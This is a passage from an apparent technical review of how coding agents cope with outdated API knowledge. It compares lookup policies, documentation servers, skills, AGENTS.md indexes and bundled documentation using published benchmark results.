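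This rule exposes a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, it would be wrong for a project that has to stay on an older release. It also checks only the version number, so an agent could install NumPy 2.5.0 and still write calls meant for 1.26.

### When to look something up

An agent could look up every library call, only calls that have failed, or only calls where its confidence is low. The best rule depends on how much time and compute a lookup takes relative to the harm a missed change could cause.

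In an example with invented numbers, an agent writes 1,000 library calls from memory, of which 950 are correct, 20 are outdated and fail, and 30 are outdated but still run. A lookup adds 1 unit of loss and always gives the right answer. A failed call adds 3 units for the repair, plus a lookup. An outdated call that still runs adds *C* units if the agent misses it. The low-confidence rule flags 95 of the correct calls, 15 of the outdated calls that would fail and 6 of the outdated calls that would still run.

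| Rule | Lookups | Missed changes | Total cost | If *C* = 5 | If *C* = 20 | If *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After a failure | 20 | 30 | 80 + 30*C* | 230 | 680 | 3,080 |
| Low confidence | 121 | 24 | 136 + 24*C* | 256 | 616 | 2,536 |

Each rule is best in one of the last three columns. Waiting for a failure is best if avoiding a missed change is worth fewer than about 9 lookups, as it might be in a script that somebody will use once. Always looking things up is best if avoiding a missed change is worth more than 36 lookups, which could easily be true for a payroll program. The low-confidence rule is best in between.

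Real lookups sometimes return the wrong page. Suppose that 2% of lookups on correct calls lead the agent to replace them with wrong ones, and that each of these mistakes also costs *C*. Always looking things up then adds 19 mistakes, and it beats the low-confidence rule only if *C* is above about 125. More generally, suppose a lookup costs *L*, has a probability *p* of fixing a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed, and has a probability *h* of introducing one. It is worth making if

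$$(p - h)\,C > L$$

If *h* is larger than *p*, the lookup isn't worth making however expensive a missed change would be.

In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) showed that this harm can be large. They gave models 622 tasks that each required a particular call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and checked whether the call was valid. They set their search system to find the right page only half the time. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

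| Rule | Common APIs | Rare APIs | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 93.7 | 38.6 | 66.4 |
| Always look up | 54.6 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Look up selectively | 94.2 | 55.4 | 74.6 |

Under the selective rule, the model drafts a call. The system then fetches documentation if the function isn't in an index of existing functions, or if the model gave any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. It fetched documentation for 3% of the common APIs and 51% of the rare ones.

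The 39-point drop on common APIs depended on the search being poor. In tests with a much smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, always looking up documentation did not hurt performance on common APIs once the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. Newer models may also be better at ignoring an irrelevant page than GPT-4o was in 2024.

A bigger problem here is that Jain and colleagues' rule targets rare APIs, but outdated APIs are often common. `np.trapz` appears in years of public code, so a model would probably write it with confidence above the 0.8 threshold and not trigger a lookup. The index check would catch it if the index matched the installed version. Neither check would catch a function that kept its name but changed its behaviour.

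Later work also favours selective lookup. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) found that retrieved material improved some results and worsened others, and recommends against always adding it. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes several methods that adapt to the task. For example, CodeRAG uses the model's probabilities to guide its search, and SelfRACG has the model indicate what information is required before the search begins.

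In *Beyond "What to Retrieve"*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) also estimate the uncertainty of each retrieved source. Their system, OpenCoder, uses these estimates to filter and rank the results. They found that the relative value of API information, project files and similar code depended on the model and on what else was in the context. Age is a separate problem, since a highly relevant page can still describe the wrong version.

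### What agents look up in practice

Gao and Chen studied which documents agents use when nobody sets such a rule. In 557 coding sessions that developers had shared, they found 3,033 instances of agents searching, reading, editing or creating documentation. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` made up 35.4% of these, and notes that agents keep for their own use made up 25.1%. API references made up only 1.3%, or 2.3% of searches and reads alone.

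Agents started 70.2% of the interactions on their own, 7.5% followed a failure, and most of the rest came from user instructions. For reading and searching alone, agents started 62.5% on their own, and 9.7% followed a failure. So agents often open documents without waiting for a failure. But they mostly opened instructions and notes about the project, which is weak evidence that they had noticed a gap in their knowledge of a library.

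Agents also ran tests less often just after consulting a document. They ran a test within the next three steps in 0.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% elsewhere in the same sessions, and a difference remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked its code against documentation, although agents could have done so in reasoning that the records don't show.

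The study covers only files in the project folder, which is its main limitation. It didn't count cases where an agent read about `numpy.percentile` on NumPy's website or in the description inside the function's source code. The 1.3% therefore doesn't measure how often agents check an API.

The labels are uncertain too. A language model sorted about 500 ambiguous files by type, and no person checked the results. Any errors would mainly affect the share of working notes. Gao and Chen looked back only four steps to decide what had prompted an interaction, so some interactions labelled as the agent's own initiative may have followed an earlier failure.

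On his personal blog, Mastykarz objects to treating the low share as a problem: "Maybe 1.3% is exactly right." An agent can write correct, current code without opening an API reference, while another might read twelve pages and still choose a deprecated development kit. He would measure whether an agent checks the decisions that depend on knowledge likely to be out of date.

He suggests that agents treat their first idea as a hypothesis. Before making a plan, an agent would check the parts that change quickly, such as the choice of development kit or the login method, and skip stable ones, such as the basics of the programming language. An agent that discovers a replacement halfway through has to undo work, and its existing plan may keep it from acting on the new information.

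This is a good criticism of counting page reads, but his alternative still requires the agent to judge which knowledge goes out of date quickly. That should be easier than noticing that a particular function has changed. A standing instruction to check the development kit before every new project would remove the need for that judgement, provided the agent follows it. If the instruction is in a skill, the agent also has to load the skill.

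Mastykarz proposes testing agents on tasks where their memory points to an older development kit, to see whether they check current guidance before committing to that kit. Koniukhova's experiment comes fairly close to this test, since she graded the finished code and logged everything the agents opened.

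## Supplying current documentation to the model

An agent that decides to check a library call still has to find documentation for the version in use. It can do this through six channels. The table shows how much context each channel uses, measured in tokens, which are the short words or parts of longer words that models process.

| Channel | How it works | Who keeps it current | Cost in context | Typical failure |
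|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The agent searches and opens pages | The owner of each site | Search results and whole pages | It finds a page for an old version |
| Documentation server | The agent sends a query and gets excerpts back | The server's operator | A tool description, plus the excerpts | A vague query returns the wrong excerpt |
| Skill | The agent sees a short description and can load the rest | The author, and the user who has to update the copy | About 100 tokens, then up to 5,000 when loaded | The agent never loads it |
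| Index in the instruction file | The agent sees a list of documents in every session | Whoever generates the list | The whole list with every request | The list belongs to another version |
| Documents inside the package | The agent opens files that came with the library | The library's developers | The pages it opens | The agent doesn't know the files exist |
| Installed source code | The agent reads the code the program will run | Nobody needs to | Often the most | The code doesn't show which function to prefer |

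Web search needs no preparation, but it also returns outdated pages. In an example from Microsoft (2026), an agent had to write a script to deploy Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI applications. After a web search, the agent chose the `az ml` command, which was deprecated for that purpose. It also encountered a Python package crash and made more than 15 tool calls before it produced any code. When it could query Microsoft's documentation directly, it chose the current command, `az cognitiveservices`, and wrote a working script. Microsoft used this example to promote its documentation server, and it doesn't show how often web search fails this way.

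### How a documentation server works

Documentation servers usually connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) explains that the application running the model, called the host, creates a client for each server. The client and server open a session, agree on what each supports, and then exchange messages. The server can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet.

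Context7, a server from Upstash, provides documentation for many public libraries. According to *Best MCP Server for Giving Coding Agents Access to Documentation*, whose publisher sells a competing product, a lookup has two steps. The agent first sends the name of a library and gets back an identifier such as `/vercel/next.js`. It then requests the documentation for that identifier, and can limit the request to one topic. The host adds the returned text to the model's context.

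The server's operator can update the documentation for everyone at once, so users don't keep old copies. The agent still has to decide to call the server and write a good query. Qt, which makes a toolkit for building applications, warns that vague queries to its server may return excerpts of little relevance. Qt also reserves the right to require a login and limit daily use.

Server quality varies too. *@skills* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 66% had signs of poor design and 5.5% had a weakness that could let hidden instructions reach the agent. The study covered all kinds of servers, so the figures for documentation servers may differ.

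Most of the evidence that these servers work comes from the organisations that run them. MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, reports that answers came about twice as fast with its server, and that without it Claude Code had to read several web pages and still gave inaccurate results. Nia, which sells a documentation tool, reports that Claude Code passed 80% of a public set of Next.js tasks with the tool and 58% without it.

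### What skills and instruction files cost

*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes how a skill loads in stages. At startup, the agent loads only the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens. It loads the main instructions only if it chooses the skill. These are in a file called `SKILL.md` and should stay below 5,000 tokens. The agent opens any further files only when it needs them.

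Google's Gemini team came to skills after trying three other channels. Its problem was that Gemini kept writing code with an old software development kit (SDK), the library that programs use to call Gemini. Mark McDonald describes the attempts in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a recorded talk from about June 2026:

1. An instruction file worked well, even with older models. But it added almost 6,000 tokens to every request, and hardly anyone found it.
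2. The team then published its documentation as plain text, with a list of pages in a file called `llms.txt`. This was always current, but agents had to work through several long pages, and many users didn't know about it.
3. Context7 put everything behind one tool that many users already had. Google was wary of depending on another company's service in its own products.
4. A skill took up about 100 tokens until the agent loaded it, and about 1,500 more afterwards.

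In a session of 50 requests, the instruction file would add 300,000 tokens in total. The skill would add 5,000 if the agent never loaded it and 80,000 if the agent loaded it at the start. Model providers often charge less for repeated text, so the difference in price is probably smaller than the difference in tokens. The saving also depends on the agent loading the skill when it needs to.

### Vercel's tests with Next.js 16

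Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites. Its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from January 2026, compares four set-ups on features that Next.js 16 introduced and the models' training data didn't cover. One of these features is `'use cache'`, a line that tells Next.js to store a result for reuse.

Vercel's first set of tests had unclear prompts and checked details of the code that didn't matter. Vercel rewrote the tests to check how the finished program behaves, and ran them repeatedly to reduce the effect of chance. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed overall and on each of three checks. The build check tests whether the project compiles, and the lint check looks for common mistakes without running the code.

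| Set-up | Overall | Build | Lint | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53 | 84 | 95 | 63 |
| Skill available | 53 | 84 | 89 | 58 |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79 | 95 | 100 | 84 |
| Index in `AGENTS.md` | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the skill was available but the agent had no instruction to load it, the agent did not load it in 56% of cases. Adding that instruction to `AGENTS.md` raised the loading rate above 95% and the pass rate to 79%.

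The agent's failure to load the skill doesn't fully explain why the skill brought no improvement. If the agent passed about 80% of tasks with the skill loaded and 53% without, loading it 44% of the time should have produced a pass rate of about 65%. The agent may have loaded it mainly for tasks it would have passed anyway, or the shortfall may be due to chance. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but all the percentages in the table are consistent with 19 tasks. In that case, the shortfall is about two tasks, and the drop from 63% to 58% on the tests is one task.

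The wording of the instruction also affected the results. When Vercel told the agent that it must invoke the skill, it read the documentation first, followed its patterns closely and missed things about the project. On the `'use cache'` task, it wrote the page correctly but left out a necessary change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill, the agent made both changes. Vercel considered this approach too fragile to rely on.

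In the best set-up, Vercel put an index of the Next.js documentation into `AGENTS.md` instead of using a skill, and stored the documents themselves in the project. Each line of the index names a folder and the files in it. Vercel cut the index from about 40 KB to 8 KB, or roughly 2,000 tokens per request, without lowering the pass rate.

Vercel gives three possible reasons for the index's success:

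- The agent doesn't have to decide whether to look something up.
- The information is there on every turn, whereas a skill's content appears only after the agent loads it.
- The agent doesn't have to choose between reading the documentation first and exploring the project first.

The first reason is a little too strong, because the index contains only file names and the agent still has to decide to open a file. But the agent no longer has to work out that relevant documentation exists. The file also included an instruction to "prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning", meaning the agent should consult the documents before relying on memory. Vercel didn't test the index without this line, so some of the improvement may come from the instruction.

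Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports a later run that covered more models, with results from March 17 for 12 agents on 21 tasks. The table shows some of the agents' pass rates.

| Model | Without `AGENTS.md` | With `AGENTS.md` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 86 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52 | 62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19 | 52 |

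All 12 improved, and the average rose from 64% to 88%, so the January result probably did not depend on one model. But Next.js describes the right-hand column as showing additional tasks that passed with documentation, so the column may leave out tasks that an agent passed without the documentation and failed with it.

### Documentation inside the Next.js package

Vercel soon made this approach part of Next.js. Since version 16.2, which Next.js (2026) announced on March 18, the package has included the full documentation as text files, so the documents match the installed version and the agent can read them offline. New projects also get an `AGENTS.md` file with the warning "Your training data is outdated" and instructions for the agent to read the relevant document before any Next.js work.

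Next.js 16.3 extended this to existing projects. Next.js adds the instructions to `AGENTS.md` automatically if it detects a coding agent when a developer starts the development server. This is on by default, according to the Next.js guide *AI agents*, but developers can turn it off.

The 16.3 text begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and warns that functions, conventions and file structure "may all differ from your training data". This wording will probably stay accurate for longer because it only tells the agent to check, whereas the 16.2 text is wrong for a model whose training data covers that version.

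Next.js withdrew its older skills about how the framework works, and similar tools on its MCP server, because the bundled documents now serve the same purpose. It kept skills for longer procedures, such as making a change and then checking the page in a browser. A small comparison by Next.js during development offers a little support for this division. On tasks that involved adopting a new feature, bundled documents scored 6 out of 7 and a skill scored 7 out of 7. The developers described these results as only directional.

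Other projects also tell models not to rely on what they learned in training. The installer for HeroUI, a set of ready-made interface components, writes a warning into `AGENTS.md` that begins "STOP. What you remember about HeroUI React v3 is WRONG for this project." Pipeline Mag's *Design Systems Are Now Writing Notes to Correct AI Memory* (2026), an AI-generated article, includes this example in its summary of a survey of 20 design systems. The survey counted such techniques but did not test whether they work.

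### Google's test with 117 prompts

Schmid and McDonald tested their Gemini API skill in March 2026 on 117 requests for Python or TypeScript code, for tasks such as building chatbots and processing documents. Each model answered with and without the skill. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 28.2% (33 prompts) without the skill to 96.6% (113 prompts) with it. Both Gemini 3.0 models started at 6.8% and also did very well with the skill.

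An answer failed if it used one of Google's old SDKs, so the test measured only whether the model switched to the new one. A program that imports the new SDK but calls a nonexistent function would pass, while a working program written with an old SDK would fail. In his talk, McDonald himself called the method "scrappy".

When tested with the skill, the model also had the system instruction from Google's command-line agent and a tool for downloading documentation, whereas the baseline had only the prompt. The results therefore don't show how much the skill, the instruction and the tool each contributed.

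The older Gemini 2.5 models gained less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning. According to McDonald's talk, these models scored 0% without the skill, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached about 50% with an early version of it. That version linked to Google's full API specifications, each more than 80,000 tokens long. After the team removed those links, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 70%, and only one model got worse, by just under two points. So some of the older models' difficulty came from the material the skill led them to read.

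McDonald found that the skill helped even Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google had released the month before. The model passed over 70% of the prompts without the skill and about 90% with it. He attributes the higher starting point partly to a later knowledge cutoff and partly to extra training on the new SDK. That training is a form of retraining, and other library developers can't apply it to Google's models.

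Google's *Improve coding agents' performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills* combines the skill with a documentation server. It reports a pass rate of 96.3% and 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than with prompting alone. The second figure doesn't mean that each answer used fewer tokens. If *T* is the average number of tokens per prompt and *p* the share of correct answers, the cost per correct answer is *T*/*p*, which also falls when more answers are correct. Google doesn't give the starting pass rate. If it was 28.2%, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the earlier test, the ratio of tokens per prompt would be

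$$\frac{T_{\text{with}}}{T_{\text{without}}} = 0.37 \times \frac{0.963}{0.282} \approx 1.26$$

so each prompt would have used about 26% more tokens.

### Whether skills help in ordinary projects

Vercel and Google tested their own material on tasks chosen because models were known to get them wrong. This is a sensible way to check whether documentation can supply knowledge a model lacks, but the results are weak evidence of how much it helps in everyday work, where a model may already know most of what it needs.

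Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public software skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench* and found almost no benefit. They wrote ten tasks for each skill and ran every task with and without it, under four combinations of model and agent program. They loaded the skill explicitly so the agent couldn't overlook it. The average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect.

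With only ten tasks per skill, the study could have missed small effects, so the few large ones are more informative. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised scores by 17.7 points, because the tasks called for that library and half of the runs without the skill never used it. A skill about a Python programming technique lowered scores by 17.0 points. In some runs, agents copied a skill's templates even where these conflicted with the task's instructions.

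These results are compatible with Vercel's and Google's. Most of the 98 skills probably described things the models could already do, while Vercel and Google supplied facts that were missing from the models' weights. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), a study of skills for particular code projects, supports this explanation. It gave GPT-5.4 one task in each of ten projects and scored the results from 0 to 10. Skills added 4.0 points in the five projects where the model had scored lowest without them, and 1.6 points in the other five.

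The same experiment compared skills with reading the source code:

| Available to GPT-5.4 | Average score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.88 | |
| Skill only | 8.68 | 51,821 |
| Source code only | 8.64 | 272,620 |
| Both | 9.01 | |

Source code and skills were about equally useful, but reading the source took five times as many tokens. The comparison excludes the work of writing the skills, which involved two models and a human expert. Source code has a major advantage for an agent whose knowledge may be outdated, because the installed copy is the version the program will run.

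*AgentScript-Eval* (2026) compared several forms of guidance for an uncommon business programming language. Agents did worse with a plugin containing 40 skills than with three skills supplied as plain documents. The cause is unclear because both the number of skills and the delivery method differed. More of the agents' programs compiled when the developers cut the main skill's opening file from 830 lines to 461 and moved the detail into smaller files. This agrees with Google's experience that a shorter skill can work better.

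### Whether agents load the right skill

Vercel's agent often ignored a skill it needed, and other studies have found the same problem. How often it happens depends partly on the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 loaded skills in all 40 of its security reviews, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in the same agent program with the same skills available, loaded none.

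Installing many irrelevant skills can also keep agents from loading the relevant ones. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three open-weight models 82 tasks with the relevant skills installed, and then added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. The share of relevant skills that the agents loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. In about half of the runs with 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents loaded no skills. They seldom loaded a wrong skill in place of the right one.

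The models still picked 73.9% of the relevant skills when Liu and colleagues asked them to choose from the full list without doing the task. Choosing seems to become harder when the model is also reading files and planning its work. The descriptions of the irrelevant skills were a large part of the problem. In a test on ten tasks, replacing the irrelevant entries with meaningless text of about the same length raised the loading rate from 18.6% to 63.9%.

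Task results can hide this failure. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 81.3% of the relevant skills with no extra skills present and 30.9% with 1,000 extra skills. But the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A strong model can often solve a task without the relevant skill. That would be less likely if the skill described a change made after the model's knowledge cutoff, which this study didn't test.

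Few projects have close to 1,000 skills. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of four among moderately popular public projects with more than one skill. In Liu and colleagues' study, the loading rate was only about six percentage points lower with ten irrelevant skills than with none. Crowding therefore can't explain why Vercel's agent didn't use its skill.

Selecting skills before the task begins can reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues had a model choose up to five skills first and showed the agent only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, this raised GLM-5's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%. Across the three models, it also cut the average number of tokens per run from almost 2 million to about 550,000. However, the selection step may leave out a skill the agent later needs.

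Lee and colleagues plan 20,400 trials with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to test how factors such as a skill's description and the strength of the instruction to use it affect whether an agent loads a relevant skill. The results so far come from models released up to about May 2026, so newer models may load skills more reliably. Small failure rates would still add up in longer jobs. If a job needs four skills and the agent has an independent 60% chance of loading each one, it loads all four only 13% of the time.

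An agent may also load a skill and not follow it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the cases with skills.

### How skills go out of date

A skill can become outdated, just as a model's memory can. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked 49 public skills against sources such as current package lists and web addresses, and confirmed that 22 (45%) contained at least one outdated assumption. The sample is small, and some of the assumptions may have mattered little, but that share is high for a format that Anthropic had introduced only the year before.

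Fan and colleagues built a program called SkillGuard to find such assumptions. It first has a model decide which values the skill depends on, such as a version number in a pin, and then checks only those. Checking every version number and web address produces many false alarms, because some appear only in comments or examples.

SkillGuard flagged 14 of the 49 skills. These included 12 of the 22 already confirmed as outdated, and a later review found that the other two were outdated as well. SkillGuard missed the remaining ten confirmed cases. It works best for changes it can look up, such as a new version or a moved address, and less well for changed settings or data formats.

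A model is much more likely to repair an outdated skill if it is told exactly what is wrong. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was outdated, it fixed 10% of cases in one attempt. When they gave it the outdated assumption that SkillGuard had found, it fixed 78%. They counted a repair as successful if the new value appeared in the text and the old one was gone, which doesn't show that the repaired skill works. The model fixed none of the three cases in which a login method had changed, probably because those repairs require more than replacing one value.

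*Repo2Skill-Evo* tested repairs after whole software releases. It covered 105 releases of 57 public projects and gave each agent a set of skills for the old version, along with the complete list of code changes. The agent had to correct what was now wrong and leave the rest alone. If *G* is the set of lines that the release made wrong and *R* is the set of old lines that the agent changed or removed, then

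$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap R|}{|G| + |R|}$$

The median release made 92 lines wrong. An agent that changed 100 lines, including 70 of those 92, would have a recall of 76%, a precision of 70% and an $F_1$ score of 73%. It would leave 22 wrong lines uncorrected.

| Model | Recall | Precision | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
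| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 55.7 | 58.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22.6 | 74.9 | 29.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best $F_1$ score of the six models, at 69.7%. GPT-5.4 found more of the outdated lines than any other model but also rewrote many that were still correct. Such rewrites may be harmless, so its low precision is less worrying than the low recall of MiniMax M2.5, which left more than three quarters of the outdated lines unchanged.

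The agents had an easier job than a real maintainer in one respect, because they knew a release had happened and had the full list of changes. Finding the affected text was still hard. On 20 of the most difficult releases, telling the agents which skill files needed changes raised the average $F_1$ score from 32.8% to 45.0%. The researchers selected releases that made something in the skills wrong, so the study can't show how often ordinary releases do. They also didn't measure how much an outdated skill harms an agent's work.

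Developers can keep skills current by shipping them inside the package, as Next.js does with its documentation. In March 2026, TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript projects, launched Intent, a tool for this. According to Vercel's *Using TanStack Intent to ship and consume agent skills*, such skills always match the installed version because they are installed and updated with the package. This ensures that the user has the right copy, but the skill can still be outdated if a developer releases a new version without revising it.

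TanStack's Intent has a command that reports skills whose sources have changed since the skills were last revised. According to *From Docs to Agents*, also by TanStack, developers can run it as part of their automatic checks to catch outdated skills before a release. TanStack's *Intent Docs* (2026) lists a September 30 version that also helps developers check the examples in their skills.

Skills that users install separately have no such protection. McDonald points out that the usual installer updates them only when somebody runs the command, and that nothing warns a user whose copy is a year old. Likewise, the skills that Next.js retired stay on a user's machine until the user runs an update to remove them.

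## Following documentation that contradicts memory or describes something new

An agent that has the right documentation page in its context can still write the wrong code. The page may contradict what the model learned in training, or describe a library or language that its training barely covered.

In the `scipy.histogram` example of a memory conflict, the model could write either of these lines:

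```python
scipy.histogram(values, bins=10)    # what the model may remember
numpy.histogram(values, bins=10)    # what the notice recommends
```

A model writes code one token at a time, and both its training and its context affect how probable each token is. Old programs in the training data make `scipy` more probable at the start of this line, while the notice in the prompt makes `numpy` more probable. The same conflict occurs at every function argument, so a model can write the new function's name and then give it an argument that belongs to the old function.

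*That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes this tension between documentation and a model's memory for code, and tries to control it with activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

### A short note, full documentation and a self-check

Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries from after December 2023: 45 deprecations or removals, 128 modifications and 97 additions. They tested 11 models whose knowledge ended before then. For each change, a model had to write a short program that demonstrated the current function. The prompt contained a brief note about the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation.

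GPT-5 mini judged whether each program adopted the change at all, and its verdicts matched human labels for 91.4% of 1,000 programs. The adoption rate is the share of programs judged to have adopted the change. The executable rate is the share of those programs that ran without an error in the library version that introduced the change. Programs that ignored the change are excluded from the executable rate because they might run by using an unrelated function.

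The executable rate therefore looks better than the overall result. Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of all programs that adopted the change and also ran:

$$0.746 \times 0.426 \approx 0.32, \qquad 0.929 \times 0.664 \approx 0.62$$

| In the prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Adopted and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 74.6 | 42.6 | about 32 |
| Note and documentation | 92.9 | 66.4 | about 62 |
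| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95.0 | 73.9 | about 70 |

The published averages give each kind of change equal weight, although the benchmark has nearly three times as many modifications as deprecations. Adding up the published counts for all 2,970 programs gives 34%, 58% and 67% instead.

The poor results with only a note are weak evidence of memory conflict. A note such as the one about `scipy.histogram` names the replacement but doesn't list its parameters, so the model has to guess them if it doesn't already know the function. The results with full documentation are a better test. The next table shows the percentage of programs that adopted each kind of change and ran, calculated from the counts.

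| Kind of change | Note | With documentation | With self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation or removal | 31 | 73 | 78 |
| Modification | 35 | 50 | 59 |
| Addition | 33 | 61 | 73 |

Once the models had documentation, modifications were the hardest changes to handle. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a function with the same name but one changed parameter conflicts more strongly with memory. Deprecations were easier, probably because the replacement is often a function the model already knows.

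The self-check is a set of instructions at the end of the prompt. The model has to confirm that the old function is gone, that the new one has all its required parameters, that no arguments are invented and that the code is valid Python. If a check fails, the model rewrites the program, but it can't run the code at any stage. The self-check and an instruction to reason before writing together raised the executable rate by 7.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 11%. The reasoning instruction accounted for less than two of those points. Ashik and colleagues think some errors are easier to find in finished code than to avoid while writing it.

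### What went wrong in the remaining programs

Even with the self-check, 195 programs did not adopt the change. In 42.1% of these, the model left out what the note and documentation required. Another 16.4% used only the old API, and 12.3% mixed old and new. Together, the last two groups made up only about 2% of all 2,970 attempts. The model probably relied on memory somewhat more often than this, because a program that keeps calling a modified function in the old way may count as an omission.

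In one case, GPT-4o mini omitted `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy 2.0.0 introduced, even though it had the documentation. It called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. With other new functions, models often invented a name, which accounted for 63% of the failures to adopt an addition.

Another 781 programs adopted the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what a function does or returns caused 16%. In one case, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new `cubature` function correctly except that it misspelled the rule name `genz-malik` as `genz-malek`.

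Nearly half of the 781 failures (47.9%) were unrelated to the update, mostly syntax errors and other ordinary coding mistakes. A better programmer with the same documentation would avoid many of them. However, Ashik and colleagues count any program that runs as correct, and some of those programs may have given wrong results.

All 11 models were small or old. GPT-4o mini did best, with a 98.6% adoption rate and a 76.6% executable rate when it had the documentation. Among the open models, larger ones generally adopted more changes, but their code didn't consistently run more often. Models trained for extended reasoning had no clear advantage. With documentation, DeepSeek's R1 models got 38% to 47% of their adopted additions to run, compared with 71% to 78% for the others.

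Ashik and colleagues encourage others to repeat the study with newer models, but nobody seems to have published a replication. Newer models had high pass rates in Vercel's and Google's tests, which suggests the study's figures are too low for current models.

### Which parts of the documentation help

Documentation can contain examples, a list of parameters, an explanation and sometimes source code. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested these separately in *NovelAPIBench*. They looked for functions that Python libraries had added or changed after December 2023 and wrote programs that were each missing a call to one of them. They kept a task only if the model under test had failed it three times without documentation and a stronger model could solve it with documentation.

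The main test used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on 1,670 tasks. A solution passed if it ran, called the intended function and used it the same way as the reference solution.

| Information in the prompt | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2 |
| Name | 20.4 |
| Name and parameters | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
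| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5 |
| Everything | 71.4 |

Examples were the most useful single item for all six models in the study. Adding the function's name and parameters to the examples raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose parameters had changed, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new functions. An example may not use the parameter that changed, so a model can follow it and still write the rest of the call the old way.

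Examples had an advantage partly because Liu and colleagues had generated the tasks from the same material. When they replaced the examples with new ones, the pass rate with everything in the prompt fell from 70.9% to 65.5% on the tasks they could compare. Examples were still best overall, but for changed functions, the new examples alone did 8 points worse than the name and parameters alone.

The pass rate also depended on model size and task difficulty. On tasks shared by three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the 7-billion-parameter model passed 71.6% with full documentation, the 14-billion one 85.0% and the 32-billion one 85.4%. The smallest model passed 86.0% of the easy tasks but only 44.4% of the hard ones, where the call had to fit into a more complicated program.

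Other text in the context can interfere with a model's use of documentation. Liu and colleagues also used a search system that returned five passages, some about other functions, and the smallest model's pass rate fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. The search often missed the right function, but on 960 tasks where it found that function in all four conditions compared, the pass rate with full documentation was still 6.4 points lower. The passages may have been incomplete, or the other functions may have distracted the model.

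Models sometimes wrote their own version of the documented function instead of using it. The smallest Qwen model did this in 7.2% of tasks and the largest in 1.0%. The benchmark counts these as failures even if the code works, which is reasonable for a test of following documentation but stricter than many users would be.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, report much smaller gains. They used two libraries from 2024, ndonnx and numba-cuda, and supplied the specification of every function a problem required, so the model didn't have to search. On the numba-cuda problems, DeepSeek-V3 solved 30.0% on the first attempt without the specifications and 39.0% with them. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 35.9% to 44.2%. The models solved some problems without the specifications by writing equivalent code that didn't need the library.

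The failures were mostly mistakes in using functions whose specifications were in the prompt. In one problem, a smaller model had to multiply an array by a number. The specification of `ndonnx.multiply` required at least one input to be an ndonnx array, and the prompt also described the function for making one. The model skipped the conversion, and the program stopped with an error.

The specifications contained parameters and descriptions but no usage examples, which may explain part of the difference, given how much examples helped in NovelAPIBench. The problems also differed, and some required several unfamiliar functions at once. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence about which documentation to write than about how well current models follow it.

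### Learning a language from its manual

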